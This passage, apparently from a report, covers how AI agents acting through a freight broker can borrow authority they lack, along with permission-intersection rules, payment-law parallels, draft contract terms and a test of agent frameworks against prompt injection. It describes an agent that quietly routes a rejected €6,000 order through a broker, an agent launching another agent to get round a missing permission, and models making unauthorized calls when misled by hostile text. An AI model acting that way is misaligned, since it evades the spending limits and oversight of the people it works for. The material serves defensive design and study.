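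*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) points out that capabilities solve the problem for a single call, but a program in a longer chain may hold several unrelated authorities at once. The paper therefore requires every later step to stay within the authority of the original request.

Language models make the problem worse. Developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). A request from another agent can therefore look to the model like an authorized order.

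### The intersection rule

Cedar can avoid lending Birch's authority to Maya by allowing only what every party permits. The delegation credentials described earlier apply this rule to the agents in a chain. To cover Maya as well, Cedar has to compare these sets:

- *U* is what the user may do.
- *D* is what the user delegated for this job.
- *I* is what the intermediary may do, with a separate set for each intermediary.
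- *R* is what the receiver allows for this kind of request.

The effective permission is *U* ∩ *D* ∩ *I* ∩ *R*, and the lowest limit applies to amounts. The entries below are invented, and the prices cover only carriage, after subtracting Birch's fee.

| Set | Actions | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| *U*: Maya, under Alder's rules | quote, book, cancel, track | €4,400 |
| *D*: Maya's instruction | quote, book | €3,400 |
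| *I*: Birch's account at Cedar | quote, book, cancel, track, redirect | €50,000 |
| *R*: Cedar's rules for agents | quote, book, cancel, track | €50,000 |

Birch's agent may get a quote and book a truck for at most €3,400. It may not cancel the truck, even though Maya, Birch and Cedar could each permit that, because Maya didn't delegate it.

The calculation needs both of Maya's sets. Without *U*, she could delegate a purchase that Alder doesn't let her make. Without *D*, the agent would inherit all her permissions and become what Reece calls an over-privileged deputy. Anyone who took over the agent would then have those permissions too.

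If Birch calls in its own name, *U* and *D* drop out of the calculation, leaving *I* ∩ *R*. The agent may then quote, book, cancel and track, at prices up to €50,000. The €6,000 truck is now allowed, although the truck and the reason for ordering it are the same as before.

Microsoft's identity system offers both arrangements. According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, a program with delegated permissions can do only what both it and its user are allowed to do. A program might have permission to read all of an organization's files, but when it acts for a user named Tom, it can read only the files Tom can read. With application permissions, the program acts for itself and Tom's limits don't apply, so only an administrator or the program's owner can consent to these permissions. Microsoft also withholds some broad permissions from AI agents, even if an administrator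 wants to grant them. Cedar's set likewise withholds "redirect".

Tom and the program both have rights in the same system, but in the freight example Maya has no account at Cedar. If *U* meant what Maya may do at Cedar, it would be empty, and Cedar would have to refuse every order that came through a broker.

The formal definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) has the same difficulty. It says a confused deputy exists when a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. An honest broker's booking fits all four conditions, since access to carriers is part of what its clients pay for. The definition works for freight only if the privilege is the right to spend Alder's money. Alder decides whether Maya has that right, while Birch can properly supply the access to Cedar.

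Cedar also has to learn *U* and *D* from someone. If Birch supplies both, it can write €50,000 for each. Signed records from Alder would prevent this, if Cedar has a reason to accept Alder's key.

### Why Birch's account might appear on an order

Cedar may see the same €6,000 order on Birch's account for very different reasons.

Somebody may have routed the request through Birch dishonestly. Perhaps Cedar stopped carrying for Alder over unpaid bills, and a buyer at Alder asked Birch to book without mentioning Alder. An outsider can also borrow the authority of an agent's user through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy.

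Alder's agent may also have found this workaround without anyone asking it to. It had to get a truck by Thursday, and Birch's agent accepted the €6,000 that Alder's purchasing system had rejected. Reid and colleagues describe a related case in which an agent that lacks a permission sets up and launches another agent to take the action for it.

Finally, Birch may be lending its authority on purpose. It buys the truck in its own name, owes Cedar the money, and sells the transport to Alder. This is ordinary brokerage, and Cedar has no reason to object.

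| Evidence | Dishonest routing | Agent found the route | Brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose Birch's account | Somebody avoiding a limit | No person | Birch, under its contract or a dispatcher's decision |
| Earlier refusal | Likely, and the person knew of it | Likely, during the same task | None, or Birch resolved the cause |
| Client's details | Missing or altered to pass a check | Often intact | Present, or withheld on terms Cedar accepted |
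| Birch's responsibility | Disputed afterward | Nobody considered it | Accepted before the order |

The last row is the most useful to Cedar, because Cedar can get Birch's commitment to pay before any order arrives. The first row requires logs from Alder and Birch. An agent's written reasoning may help explain why it changed its route, but Reid and colleagues caution that such reasoning doesn't always match the strategy the model follows.

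The intersection rule also misses collusion, in which two programs combine permissions that each properly holds. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of two phone apps, one allowed to read email credentials and the other allowed to use the internet, which together can send the credentials out. If one of Alder's agents knew the customer's name and another could contact carriers, checking each request against its sender's permissions might miss a leak of the name to a carrier, so Alder would have to track where the name went.

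### Stripped payment messages

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A bank in New York may process a dollar payment for a customer it has never met, at the request of a foreign bank it knows well. US law requires it to block or reject payments involving certain people and countries, so its software compares the names in each payment message with official lists.

From as early as 1995 until January 2007, Lloyds TSB, a British bank, removed customer names, bank names and addresses from payment messages so that the payments would pass these filters. Staff called this "repairing" or "stripping". The practice let through more than $350 million in transactions for customers from Iran, Sudan and other sanctioned countries, according to the Department of Justice's *Lloyds TSB Bank Plc Agrees to Forfeit $350 Million* (2009). The payments appeared to come from Lloyds, as Iran Watch's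 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement with Britain's Lloyds Bank* describes. The American banks therefore checked them as they would check Lloyds's own payments, much as Cedar would check only Birch's account.

Lloyds accepted responsibility on 9 January 2009 and agreed to forfeit $350 million, half to the United States and half to New York County. On 22 December, the U.S. Treasury (2009) announced a $217 million settlement over the same conduct. The Treasury counted at least 4,281 transfers worth nearly $37 million between June 2003 and August 2006, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Lloyds to pay US$217 million in Treasury settlement* (2009). The Treasury's figure is far below the Justice Department's total, partly because it covers a shorter period.

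Banks could also hide customers' names without deleting anything, by using a cover payment. The sender's bank sent the full details directly to the recipient's bank in a message called an MT 103. It moved the money separately through intermediary banks using an MT 202, which didn't have to name the customers. Banks had legitimate reasons to do this, such as lower costs and fewer delays from time zone differences, but it meant the intermediaries couldn't screen the customers' names.

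SWIFT, the network that carries these messages, planned to introduce a replacement, MT 202 COV, in November 2009. It has mandatory fields for the sender and the recipient, and SWIFT would reject any message that left one blank. Finextra's *Lloyds TSB pays $350 million to settle cover payments charges* reported that new rules for the two main US wire systems would follow in late 2010.

In May 2009, the Basel Committee, a group of international bank supervisors, published *Due diligence and transparency regarding cover payment messages*, its guidance on using the new message. Under the guidance, banks should not delete or alter information, or choose a particular kind of message, to keep another bank from detecting something. Where the law allows, they should also answer one another's questions about the parties to a payment.

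The guidance prohibits hiding information for a particular purpose. In freight, Birch may have a good reason to leave out Alder's name, such as protecting its client list, but it should not do so to keep Cedar from refusing Alder.

The new message left several gaps:

- SWIFT can detect an empty field, but a false name fills the field as well as a true one. The sender's bank has to verify its own customer.
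- The guidance covers only intermediaries in a third country, and only the first such bank there. It treats the EU and the wider European Economic Area as one country.
- It creates no new legal duties. The Basel Committee still lists it as current, but national law decides what each bank must do.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, has a broader "travel rule" that requires the sender's details to stay with a payment from bank to bank. The version FATF (2025) published on 18 June 2025 clarifies who must include the information and keep it unchanged. For cross-border payments between individuals above $1,000 or €1,000, the standard details are name, address and date of birth. Institutions will also need tools against fraud and error, such as checks that an account belongs to the intended recipient.

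Countries have until the end of 2030 to put FATF's revised Travel Rule into effect, although FATF's changes usually apply immediately, as CGAP's *The FATF's Revised Travel Rule* notes. In June 2026, FATF (2026) was still asking for comments on its guidance. Card purchases of goods and services remain exempt from the full requirements, which could cover many purchases by shopping agents.

Even with full compliance, a bank would know who is paying but not what that person approved. A payment message could name Maya correctly and leave out her €4,000 limit. Banks can also be prosecuted for removing names, while a broker that drops Alder's name from an agent's message may only be breaching a contract.

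### A test of three agent frameworks

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines how common software for building agents handles borrowed authority, based on the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three can limit which tools an agent may use, but none checks by default whether the specific values in each call are authorized. At Birch, such software would confirm that the agent may use the booking tool and that the price is a number, but it wouldn't check whether €6,000 is too much for Maya's order.

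He then tested a simulated merchant whose agent could change the account that receives the merchant's money. The test assumed that hostile text had already caused the model to propose an attacker's account. LangChain's default settings allowed the change. A similar attack succeeded with LlamaIndex.

The remedy was ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It uses ordinary code to check whether the tool is allowed, whether values such as account numbers are on an approved list, whether the amount is under a ceiling, and whether the call has a key that prevents duplicates. It refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error, and it denied the identical account change.

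ScopeGate also denied all 48 malformed or disguised calls in a fixed set. These tests had exposed a fault in an earlier version, which accepted a payment "amount" that wasn't a number. In another test, a model got 40 tries to get an unauthorized call past ScopeGate and saw the reason for each denial. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all.

These results are encouraging, but Mellafe Zuvic was testing his own product, and the payments were simulated. ScopeGate also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in one test, which is too few to estimate how often it would wrongly block one. A program that blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow 10 in a row about 6% of the time.

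A companion test measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action when the hostile text presented it as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models did so 60% of the time on average and the 15 flagship models 19%, so choosing a better model would reduce the problem but not remove it.

ScopeGate's limits must come from the company that runs the agent and never from a model's output, because text that misleads the model could otherwise change the limit too. This rule works for a fixed ceiling on Birch's account. It is harder to apply to Maya's €4,000 limit, because she gave it in a sentence that a model then interpreted. To follow the rule strictly, Alder would have to let her type the amount into a form.

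### What Birch and Cedar should check

Birch should check first, because it receives Alder's request and its agent is the potential confused deputy. Its booking tool can require an order number, and ordinary software can then attach the credential and limit for that order. The agent should never choose between Maya's token and Birch's own account.

Cedar can't be sure that Birch does this, so it needs checks of its own:

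1. Every order must state whether Birch is buying for itself or for a client. Cedar rejects a blank, as SWIFT does.
2. For a client's order, Cedar compares the action, price and number of trucks with limits that Alder signed. If a limit is missing, Cedar asks for it. It doesn't assume that there is none.
3. For Birch's own order, Cedar confirms that the contract makes Birch liable. It can also set a lower ceiling for Birch's agent than for its human dispatchers.
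4. The two kinds of order use different credentials, so a client's order can't go through on Birch's own account by mistake.
5. Cedar looks at the load as well as the caller. If it has stopped carrying for Alder, a pickup at Alder's warehouse should prompt a question no matter who books the truck.
6. Cedar repeats the check before each consequential action, such as a higher price, a second truck or a new destination.

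Reid and colleagues recommend the last check particularly after handoffs, delays and retries. If Alder withdraws Maya's authority while a job is running, the withdrawal should interrupt the job, but a check made only at the start would miss it.

### Signs in the logs

Cedar can look for these patterns:

- An order that Cedar refused from Alder comes back minutes later from Birch, with the same pickup, destination and temperature.
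- Birch marks an order as its own, but the message contains a client's reference number.
- The share of orders that Birch places in its own name jumps from 20% to 70% in the month after Cedar starts asking for clients' signatures.
- The client field contains the same name on every order, or a word like "various".
- A new agent ID appears, makes one large booking and never calls again.

None of these proves wrongdoing, but the pattern gives Cedar a reason to ask. Birch might resubmit a refused order because it has agreed to guarantee payment, which is a legitimate service.

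The logs need enough detail for such a search. Reid and colleagues want a separate ID for each running agent and a record of whom it served on each task. If all of Birch's agents share one account and nobody records the client, even Birch may not be able to find out who asked for a truck.

Reece recommends recording whether the authorization was valid separately from whether the action went ahead. Suppose Birch's agent presents Maya's approval twice. The first record should show a valid approval and a booking, and the second should show a valid approval that Cedar refused because the agent had already used it. If the log contained only "refused", Cedar couldn't tell a reused approval from a forged one.

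### The cost of refusing honest brokers

Brokers already use AI agents to book freight. Reid and colleagues report that HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates and arrange bookings for DHL, Ryder and Flexport, though people still do most of the work on the carriers' side. A carrier that refused every agent with borrowed access would turn away a growing source of business. Small shippers would suffer most, since many have no accounts with carriers and so use a broker.

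Even a fairly accurate check will stop more honest orders than dishonest ones if dishonest ones are rare. Suppose Cedar gets 1,000 broker orders a month and five of them borrow authority improperly. Its check catches four of the five and wrongly stops 2% of the other 995, or about 20. About five of every six orders it stops are honest.

If Cedar loses €300 in profit on each honest order it refuses, the check costs about €6,000 a month and prevents four bad orders. It is worth the money only if a bad order costs more than about €1,500 on average. An unpaid truck at €3,400 would exceed that, but a small overcharge that Birch refunds the next day wouldn't.

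Cedar can lose fewer orders by asking whom a broker is buying for before it refuses. Most honest brokers can confirm within minutes that they are buying for themselves, or get the client's signature, so Cedar loses only the orders that can't wait. Birch could also keep its client list private by agreeing to name a client only if Cedar asks about a particular load. Cedar should refuse immediately only if the order exceeds a signed limit or comes from a client it has already turned away, and Birch has not accepted the risk in writing.

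## Settling responsibility by contract and law

Suppose the checks fail to stop Birch's agent from booking a €9,000 express truck from Cedar, and Cedar delivers the load to Lyon and sends its invoice. Maya allowed €4,000 including Birch's €600 fee, which left at most €3,400 for carriage, so someone has to pay the other €5,600.

Who that is depends on where the limit failed and on whether Birch bought the truck in its own name or in Alder's.

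| What went wrong | Birch bought in its own name | Birch booked in Alder's name |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's agent wrote €10,000 instead of €4,000 | Birch pays Cedar and bills Alder | Alder probably owes Cedar the full price |
| Birch's agent changed €4,000 to €10,000 | Birch owes Cedar €9,000 but can't bill Alder more than €4,000 | Alder probably doesn't owe the extra, and Cedar can claim it from Birch |
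| Alder's signed €4,000 limit reached Cedar, which never checked it | Birch still owes Cedar, unless their contract made the check a condition | Cedar will struggle to get the extra from Alder, and its claim against Birch is weaker |

In the first row, Alder might try to recover from the company that sold it the agent, but software contracts usually cap such claims at a low figure. In the second, Cedar's claim rests on the rule that a person who makes a contract on someone else's behalf implicitly promises to have the authority to do so. English courts have awarded damages for breaking that promise since *Collen v Wright* in 1857, but the promise doesn't protect an outsider who knew the authority was missing. In the third row, Birch could argue that Cedar had the limit in its own files.

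Alder did get its load delivered, so even without a binding contract, a court might make it pay a reasonable price for a service it knowingly accepted.

### When two programs make a contract

In the United States, the €9,000 order isn't invalid merely because no person at any of the three companies read it before the truck left. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions. It applies only if both sides have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from their behavior. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

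Attribution is a question of fact under UETA. Cedar has to show that the order was Birch's act and can use any evidence, including how well a security procedure works. A valid signature from Birch's key would help a great deal.

UETA also has two rules about errors, and E-SIGN has neither. Under the first, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one side follows it, that side can avoid the effect of a faulty message if the procedure would have exposed the error. Suppose Alder and Birch agree that Birch's agent will send the price limit back for confirmation before it books. Alder's software is ready to compare the figure with Maya's, but Birch's agent skips the step. Alder could then avoid being bound by the €10,000 limit, even though its own agent wrote it.

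The second rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's program, if the program offered no chance to prevent or correct it. It might help Maya if she typed "11" instead of "1" into Birch's booking chat. It wouldn't help if Alder's agent made the mistake, because no individual was dealing with Birch's program. Maya would also have to report the error promptly, return what she received and get no benefit from it. Those conditions are hard to meet once a truck has reached Lyon.

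Any other error falls under the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, adopted a newer set of rules in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published this Model Law on Automated Contracting with a guide for legislators. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can respond differently to the same input, as language models often do. Its main rules for the €9,000 order are these:

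- The parties' agreed procedure determines whose action it was. Without one, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
- A surprising outcome isn't enough to disown the action.
- The other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

Countries that enact the law can leave out the third rule, and companies can agree to exclude it. Under this rule, Birch could resist Cedar's invoice if €9,000 was so far above the normal price that Cedar should have noticed. Birch would lose that argument in a week when every carrier was charging €8,000. Its case would be stronger if the order had arrived with Alder's €4,000 limit attached.

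A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider enacting this one, but it is unclear whether any has. The "over one hundred jurisdictions" in the UN Information Service's announcement (2024) have enacted UNCITRAL's other electronic commerce texts. For now, Cedar should treat the Model Law as a source of contract terms. A Dutch or French court would probably apply its national law to this shipment, unless the companies had chosen another country's law.

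### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, is the best-known case about a contract that two programs made at a price far from the market rate.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where one of its own programs copied prices from other exchanges and placed most of the orders. In April 2017, Quoine's staff failed to update part of the system, and the program stopped placing new orders. A program run by B2C2, a trading firm, could no longer calculate a price from the few orders left. It instead used a fallback its programmer had entered for such cases, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

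The missing orders also caused Quoine's software to register a collateral shortfall for some customers who had borrowed to trade. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 bitcoin it would have received at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

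B2C2 won by four judges to one. Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible, so it had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. At common law, that defense required the customers to be mistaken about a term of the contract and B2C2 to have actually known of the mistake. A program can't know anything in this sense, so the majority examined what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price without expecting anybody to trade at it by mistake. The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

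Judge Mance disagreed and would have allowed the reversal, because any reasonable trader who learned of these prices would have realized at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. UNCITRAL's optional rule is closer to his view than to the majority's, since it covers what a party should have known. A court in a country that adopted that rule might therefore allow the same trades to be reversed.

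The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed instructions, such as B2C2's, which offered 10 bitcoin because one man had typed that number. But if Cedar's agent uses a language model to set prices, perhaps no employee ever considered €9,000 for this route. A court could look at who set the agent's goals and ceilings, or at who saw the price before the truck left, but the Singapore judgment doesn't settle which of them counts. Cedar should record why it chose its price limits, because it may later be the best evidence of what its staff knew.

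Quoine's more practical mistake was to promise that trades were final, with no exception for obvious errors. Many stock exchanges have rules for canceling trades priced far from the market. Birch and Cedar could add a similar rule to their contract in one sentence.

### What payment systems and trading partners agreed

Banks and large traders stopped relying on the general law to settle these questions long ago. Each of the following arrangements requires the party relying on an electronic instruction to check something specific, but they differ in who bears the loss.

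**ACH debits.** The Automated Clearing House (ACH) network moves money between US bank accounts. When a gym collects its monthly fee, the gym's bank sends a debit through the network to the customer's bank. Under the rules of Nacha, which governs the network, the gym's bank warrants that the customer authorized the debit. The customer's bank doesn't have to see the authorization before it takes the money from the customer's account. If the customer disputes the debit in time, the customer's bank can return the debit, and the gym's bank recovers the money from the gym if it can.

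Birch could give Cedar the same warranty. Cedar would rely on what Birch said about Alder, and Birch would pay if that was wrong, whether or not Birch was at fault. The arrangement works for banks because the warranting bank is supervised, usually solvent, and free to drop a client whose debits are often returned, but a small broker may be none of these.

A consumer's bank generally has about 60 days to return an unauthorized debit, but a business account's bank usually has only two banking days. A company that checks its account once a month can therefore miss the deadline for an automatic return. Its bank can still bring a warranty claim for up to a year, but that means a dispute between banks.

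Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a US model statute, covers most business wire transfers. If the receiving bank and its customer agreed on a security procedure, the customer bears the loss from a fraudulent order only if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank, acting in good faith, followed both the procedure and any written limits on which orders to accept. The customer can still shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief didn't get in through the customer's staff or systems.

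Two appeals cases show how this works. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves sent more than $588,000 out of a construction company's account. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as high-risk, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings, and the court found the bank's security procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the bank had offered to require two people for every transfer. The customer declined in writing and had to bear the loss when a thief took $440,000.

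Article 4A doesn't govern truck bookings, but Alder and Birch could write similar terms into their contract. If Alder gave Birch a written ceiling of €5,000 per order and Birch's agent accepted an order for €9,600, Birch would bear the excess. If Birch offered a second confirmation for large orders and Alder turned it off to save time, Alder would bear the excess.

**Payment initiators in the EU.** In EU law, a payment initiation service is an app that can start a transfer from a customer's bank account at the customer's request. It resembles Birch because it passes on an instruction from somebody the recipient may never have met. Under the second Payment Services Directive, the customer reports an unauthorized payment to their own bank, which normally must refund it by the end of the next business day. If the app was responsible, it must immediately compensate the bank. The app has the burden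 of proving that, for its part of the process, the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded and that no technical fault affected it. It must also carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

For online payments, the bank has to tie the customer's approval to the exact amount and payee. An app that changed €4,000 to €9,000 would need a new approval. But if Maya approved €9,000 because her agent had misled her, the payment would probably count as authorized, and she couldn't claim this refund.

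This arrangement is best for the person at the start of the chain, who can go to one company without having to find out who made the mistake. It is expensive for the bank, which pays first. EU lawmakers provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the directive, so companies copying these terms should check the new text.

Retailers, carmakers and freight companies have exchanged orders between computers for decades, using fixed formats known as electronic data interchange (EDI). They usually sign an interchange agreement before they start. The American Bar Association published a model agreement in 1990, and the European Commission published one in 1994.

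These agreements require the recipient to confirm that a message arrived in readable form. Under the American model, a recipient that gets a garbled message must tell the sender promptly. If it doesn't, and the sender can be identified, the sender's record of the message prevails. The confirmation shows only that the message arrived, so the parties list separately which orders also need an acceptance.

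Both models cover the network companies that carry messages. In the European one, a company that uses such an intermediary is liable for damage the intermediary causes, and a company that makes its partner use one is liable for that choice. Applying this rule to brokers would put the loss from Birch's change on Alder, which chose Birch. The ACH approach puts the loss on Birch, which is better because Birch can check its own messages and Alder can't see them. As written, the European clause wouldn't cover Birch, since Birch buys and sells transport as well as transmitting data.

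| Arrangement | What the relying party checks | Who bears an unauthorized instruction |
|---|---|---|
| ACH | That the debit is in order; it doesn't check the authorization | The sender's bank, then the sender |
| Article 4A | The agreed security procedure and the customer's written limits | The customer if the bank did its part, otherwise the bank |
| EU payment initiation | The customer's approval of the amount and payee | The customer's bank first, then the app if responsible |
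| EDI agreements | That the message is readable, plus any agreed security steps | Whoever the agreement names |

Cedar could combine two of these approaches by accepting Birch's warranty that the client approved the order, as in ACH, and carrying out an agreed set of checks, as in Article 4A. Birch would pay for a false order unless Cedar had skipped an agreed check that would have caught it.

### Purchases by agents on cards and platforms

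Card networks already let a buyer dispute a purchase with the bank that issued the card, which can take the money back from the seller through the seller's bank. If the issuing bank authenticated the buyer for an online purchase, it usually bears any loss from fraud instead of the seller. Visa's and Mastercard's agent programs help a seller recognize an approved agent, but recognizing the agent doesn't establish that its user wanted the purchase.

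US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. Use doesn't count as unauthorized if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority from the holder. If Maya gave her agent a card and it spent more than she allowed, the bank could argue that she had authorized it to use the card and that her spending limit was a matter between her and the agent's supplier. How this applies to software is unsettled. Sellers that accept agents' card purchases should ask their own bank what evidence it would need to win such a dispute.

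Platforms can also set rules in their terms of use. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) demanded that this agent identify itself, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require, and that Perplexity respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against unauthorized computer access.

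The dispute raises the question of whether an agent with a customer's permission also needs permission from the company whose system it uses. Cedar could face the same question. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), suggested that the company's permission is needed. Users had shared their logins with another company, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Facebook could still revoke that company's access, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. In March 2026 a trial judge ruled for Amazon on similar grounds. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, and ordered it to stop.

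The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, asked only who had "accessed" Amazon's computers and didn't decide whose permission counts. His answer was probably the user. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and received instructions back, but on the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

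Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms for users.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then relied more on its terms. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, with a notice that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' passwords. Meta has said that the agent can use stored credentials without seeing them.

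Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day, accusing it of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December she dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*), though Amazon still has to prove them.

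So a user's permission has been enough to defeat one early request for a court order under two computer-access laws. That permission doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent, and it doesn't release the user from Amazon's terms. It would help Birch even less, because Birch's server sends requests directly to Cedar's, while Perplexity had no such direct contact with Amazon. If Cedar told Birch to stop, a US court could well treat further calls as Birch's own access, even if Maya had permitted them.

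### Draft terms for Birch and Cedar

Birch and Cedar can settle most of this before the first order. The draft below uses plain words and invented figures, and a lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law.

1. **Authority.** "Whenever Birch's agent sends an order for a client, Birch promises that the client approved the load, route, date, number of trucks and maximum price. If this is untrue, Birch pays Cedar's price and reasonable costs, even if Birch wasn't at fault."
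2. **Cedar's checks.** "Before dispatch, Cedar verifies Birch's signature and compares the order with every limit it has received. If Cedar skips a check that would have caught the problem, Cedar bears the resulting loss."
3. **Unusual prices.** "If the price is more than twice the average of the last 20 similar bookings, there is no contract until a person at each company confirms it."
4. **Subcontractors.** "Neither company passes on an order until the subcontractor has accepted all limits that apply to its work. Each company is liable for its subcontractors as if it had done the work itself."
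5. **Logs.** "Each company keeps the original messages, signatures, limits and check results for three years. It provides the records of a disputed order within five working days."
6. **Compromise.** "A company that suspects someone else controls its agent or keys calls the other's emergency number immediately. It bears the loss from false orders sent before the call. The other company bears the loss from orders it accepts more than 15 minutes after the call."
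7. **Caps.** "Neither company owes more than €50,000 for one unauthorized order or €250,000 in a year. The caps don't apply to deliberate wrongdoing or where the law forbids them."
8. **Audit.** "Once a year, an independent auditor compares 50 of Birch's orders with the clients' own instructions. The auditor reports errors to Cedar but doesn't disclose clients' names."

The third term would have stopped the express truck. If similar bookings averaged €3,400, any price above €6,800 would have needed a person's approval.

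Terms 1 and 2 reverse part of the opening table. In that table, Birch owed Cedar the full €9,000 when Birch bought the truck in its own name and Cedar ignored Alder's signed limit. Under the draft, Cedar loses the €5,600. Cedar may resist this change, but without it, Cedar would have little reason to spend money on checks that mostly protect others.

Birch will want a matching promise from Alder to pay when Alder's agent writes the wrong limit. Birch may also raise its fee to cover the risk it accepts in the first term. If Birch can't afford a large claim, its promise needs to be backed by insurance or a deposit.

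The three years of logs follow the CMR convention on road freight, which generally gives parties one year to sue over a shipment and three years in cases of willful misconduct. The convention also limits a carrier's liability for lost goods to 8.33 special drawing rights (an international unit of account) per kilogram, and a contract can't lower that limit. For 20 metric tons, the limit is 166,600 units, or roughly €200,000, so the €50,000 cap wouldn't apply if Cedar lost the load.

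The audit gives Cedar some evidence of whether Birch reports its clients' wishes accurately, but 50 orders is a small sample. Even if the auditor found no errors, Birch's true error rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 orders without an error.

### Losses a contract can't recover

The draft binds only Birch and Cedar. They can't use it to make Alder pay for a truck, because Alder hasn't agreed to it. Many legal systems let two parties give a third a benefit, so the agreement could let Alder enforce its confidentiality limit directly against Cedar, but it would have to do so clearly. Amazon has the same difficulty with agent makers, since its customers accepted its Conditions of Use but the maker of a customer's agent may not have.

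Even a party that is clearly liable may be unable to pay. If Birch goes bankrupt the week after the €9,000 booking, Cedar joins Birch's other creditors and may get only a small fraction of the money. Some harm also can't be refunded. If Birch's agent gives Dorval's name to a carrier that then approaches Dorval directly, Alder may lose a customer and be unable to prove what that customer was worth.

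Many claims also aren't worth pursuing. If Cedar has a 60% chance of winning the disputed €5,600, its claim is worth €3,360 on average. If the case would cost Cedar €4,000 that it can't recover, it should drop the claim. The EU has a simplified procedure for cross-border claims of up to €5,000, which Cedar might use by giving up €600.

Smaller errors are worse in this respect. If Birch's agent rounds 200 orders up by €40 each, its clients lose €8,000 in total, but no single client loses enough to justify hiring a lawyer, or perhaps even to notice. An agreement can deal with such errors better than a court can. Birch and each client could automatically compare invoices with signed limits every month, and Birch could credit any excess on the next bill without anyone having to make a claim. For larger orders, Cedar could hold a €20,000 deposit from Birch and deduct undisputed losses from it.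 Birch would then decide whether a disputed amount is worth a lawsuit.
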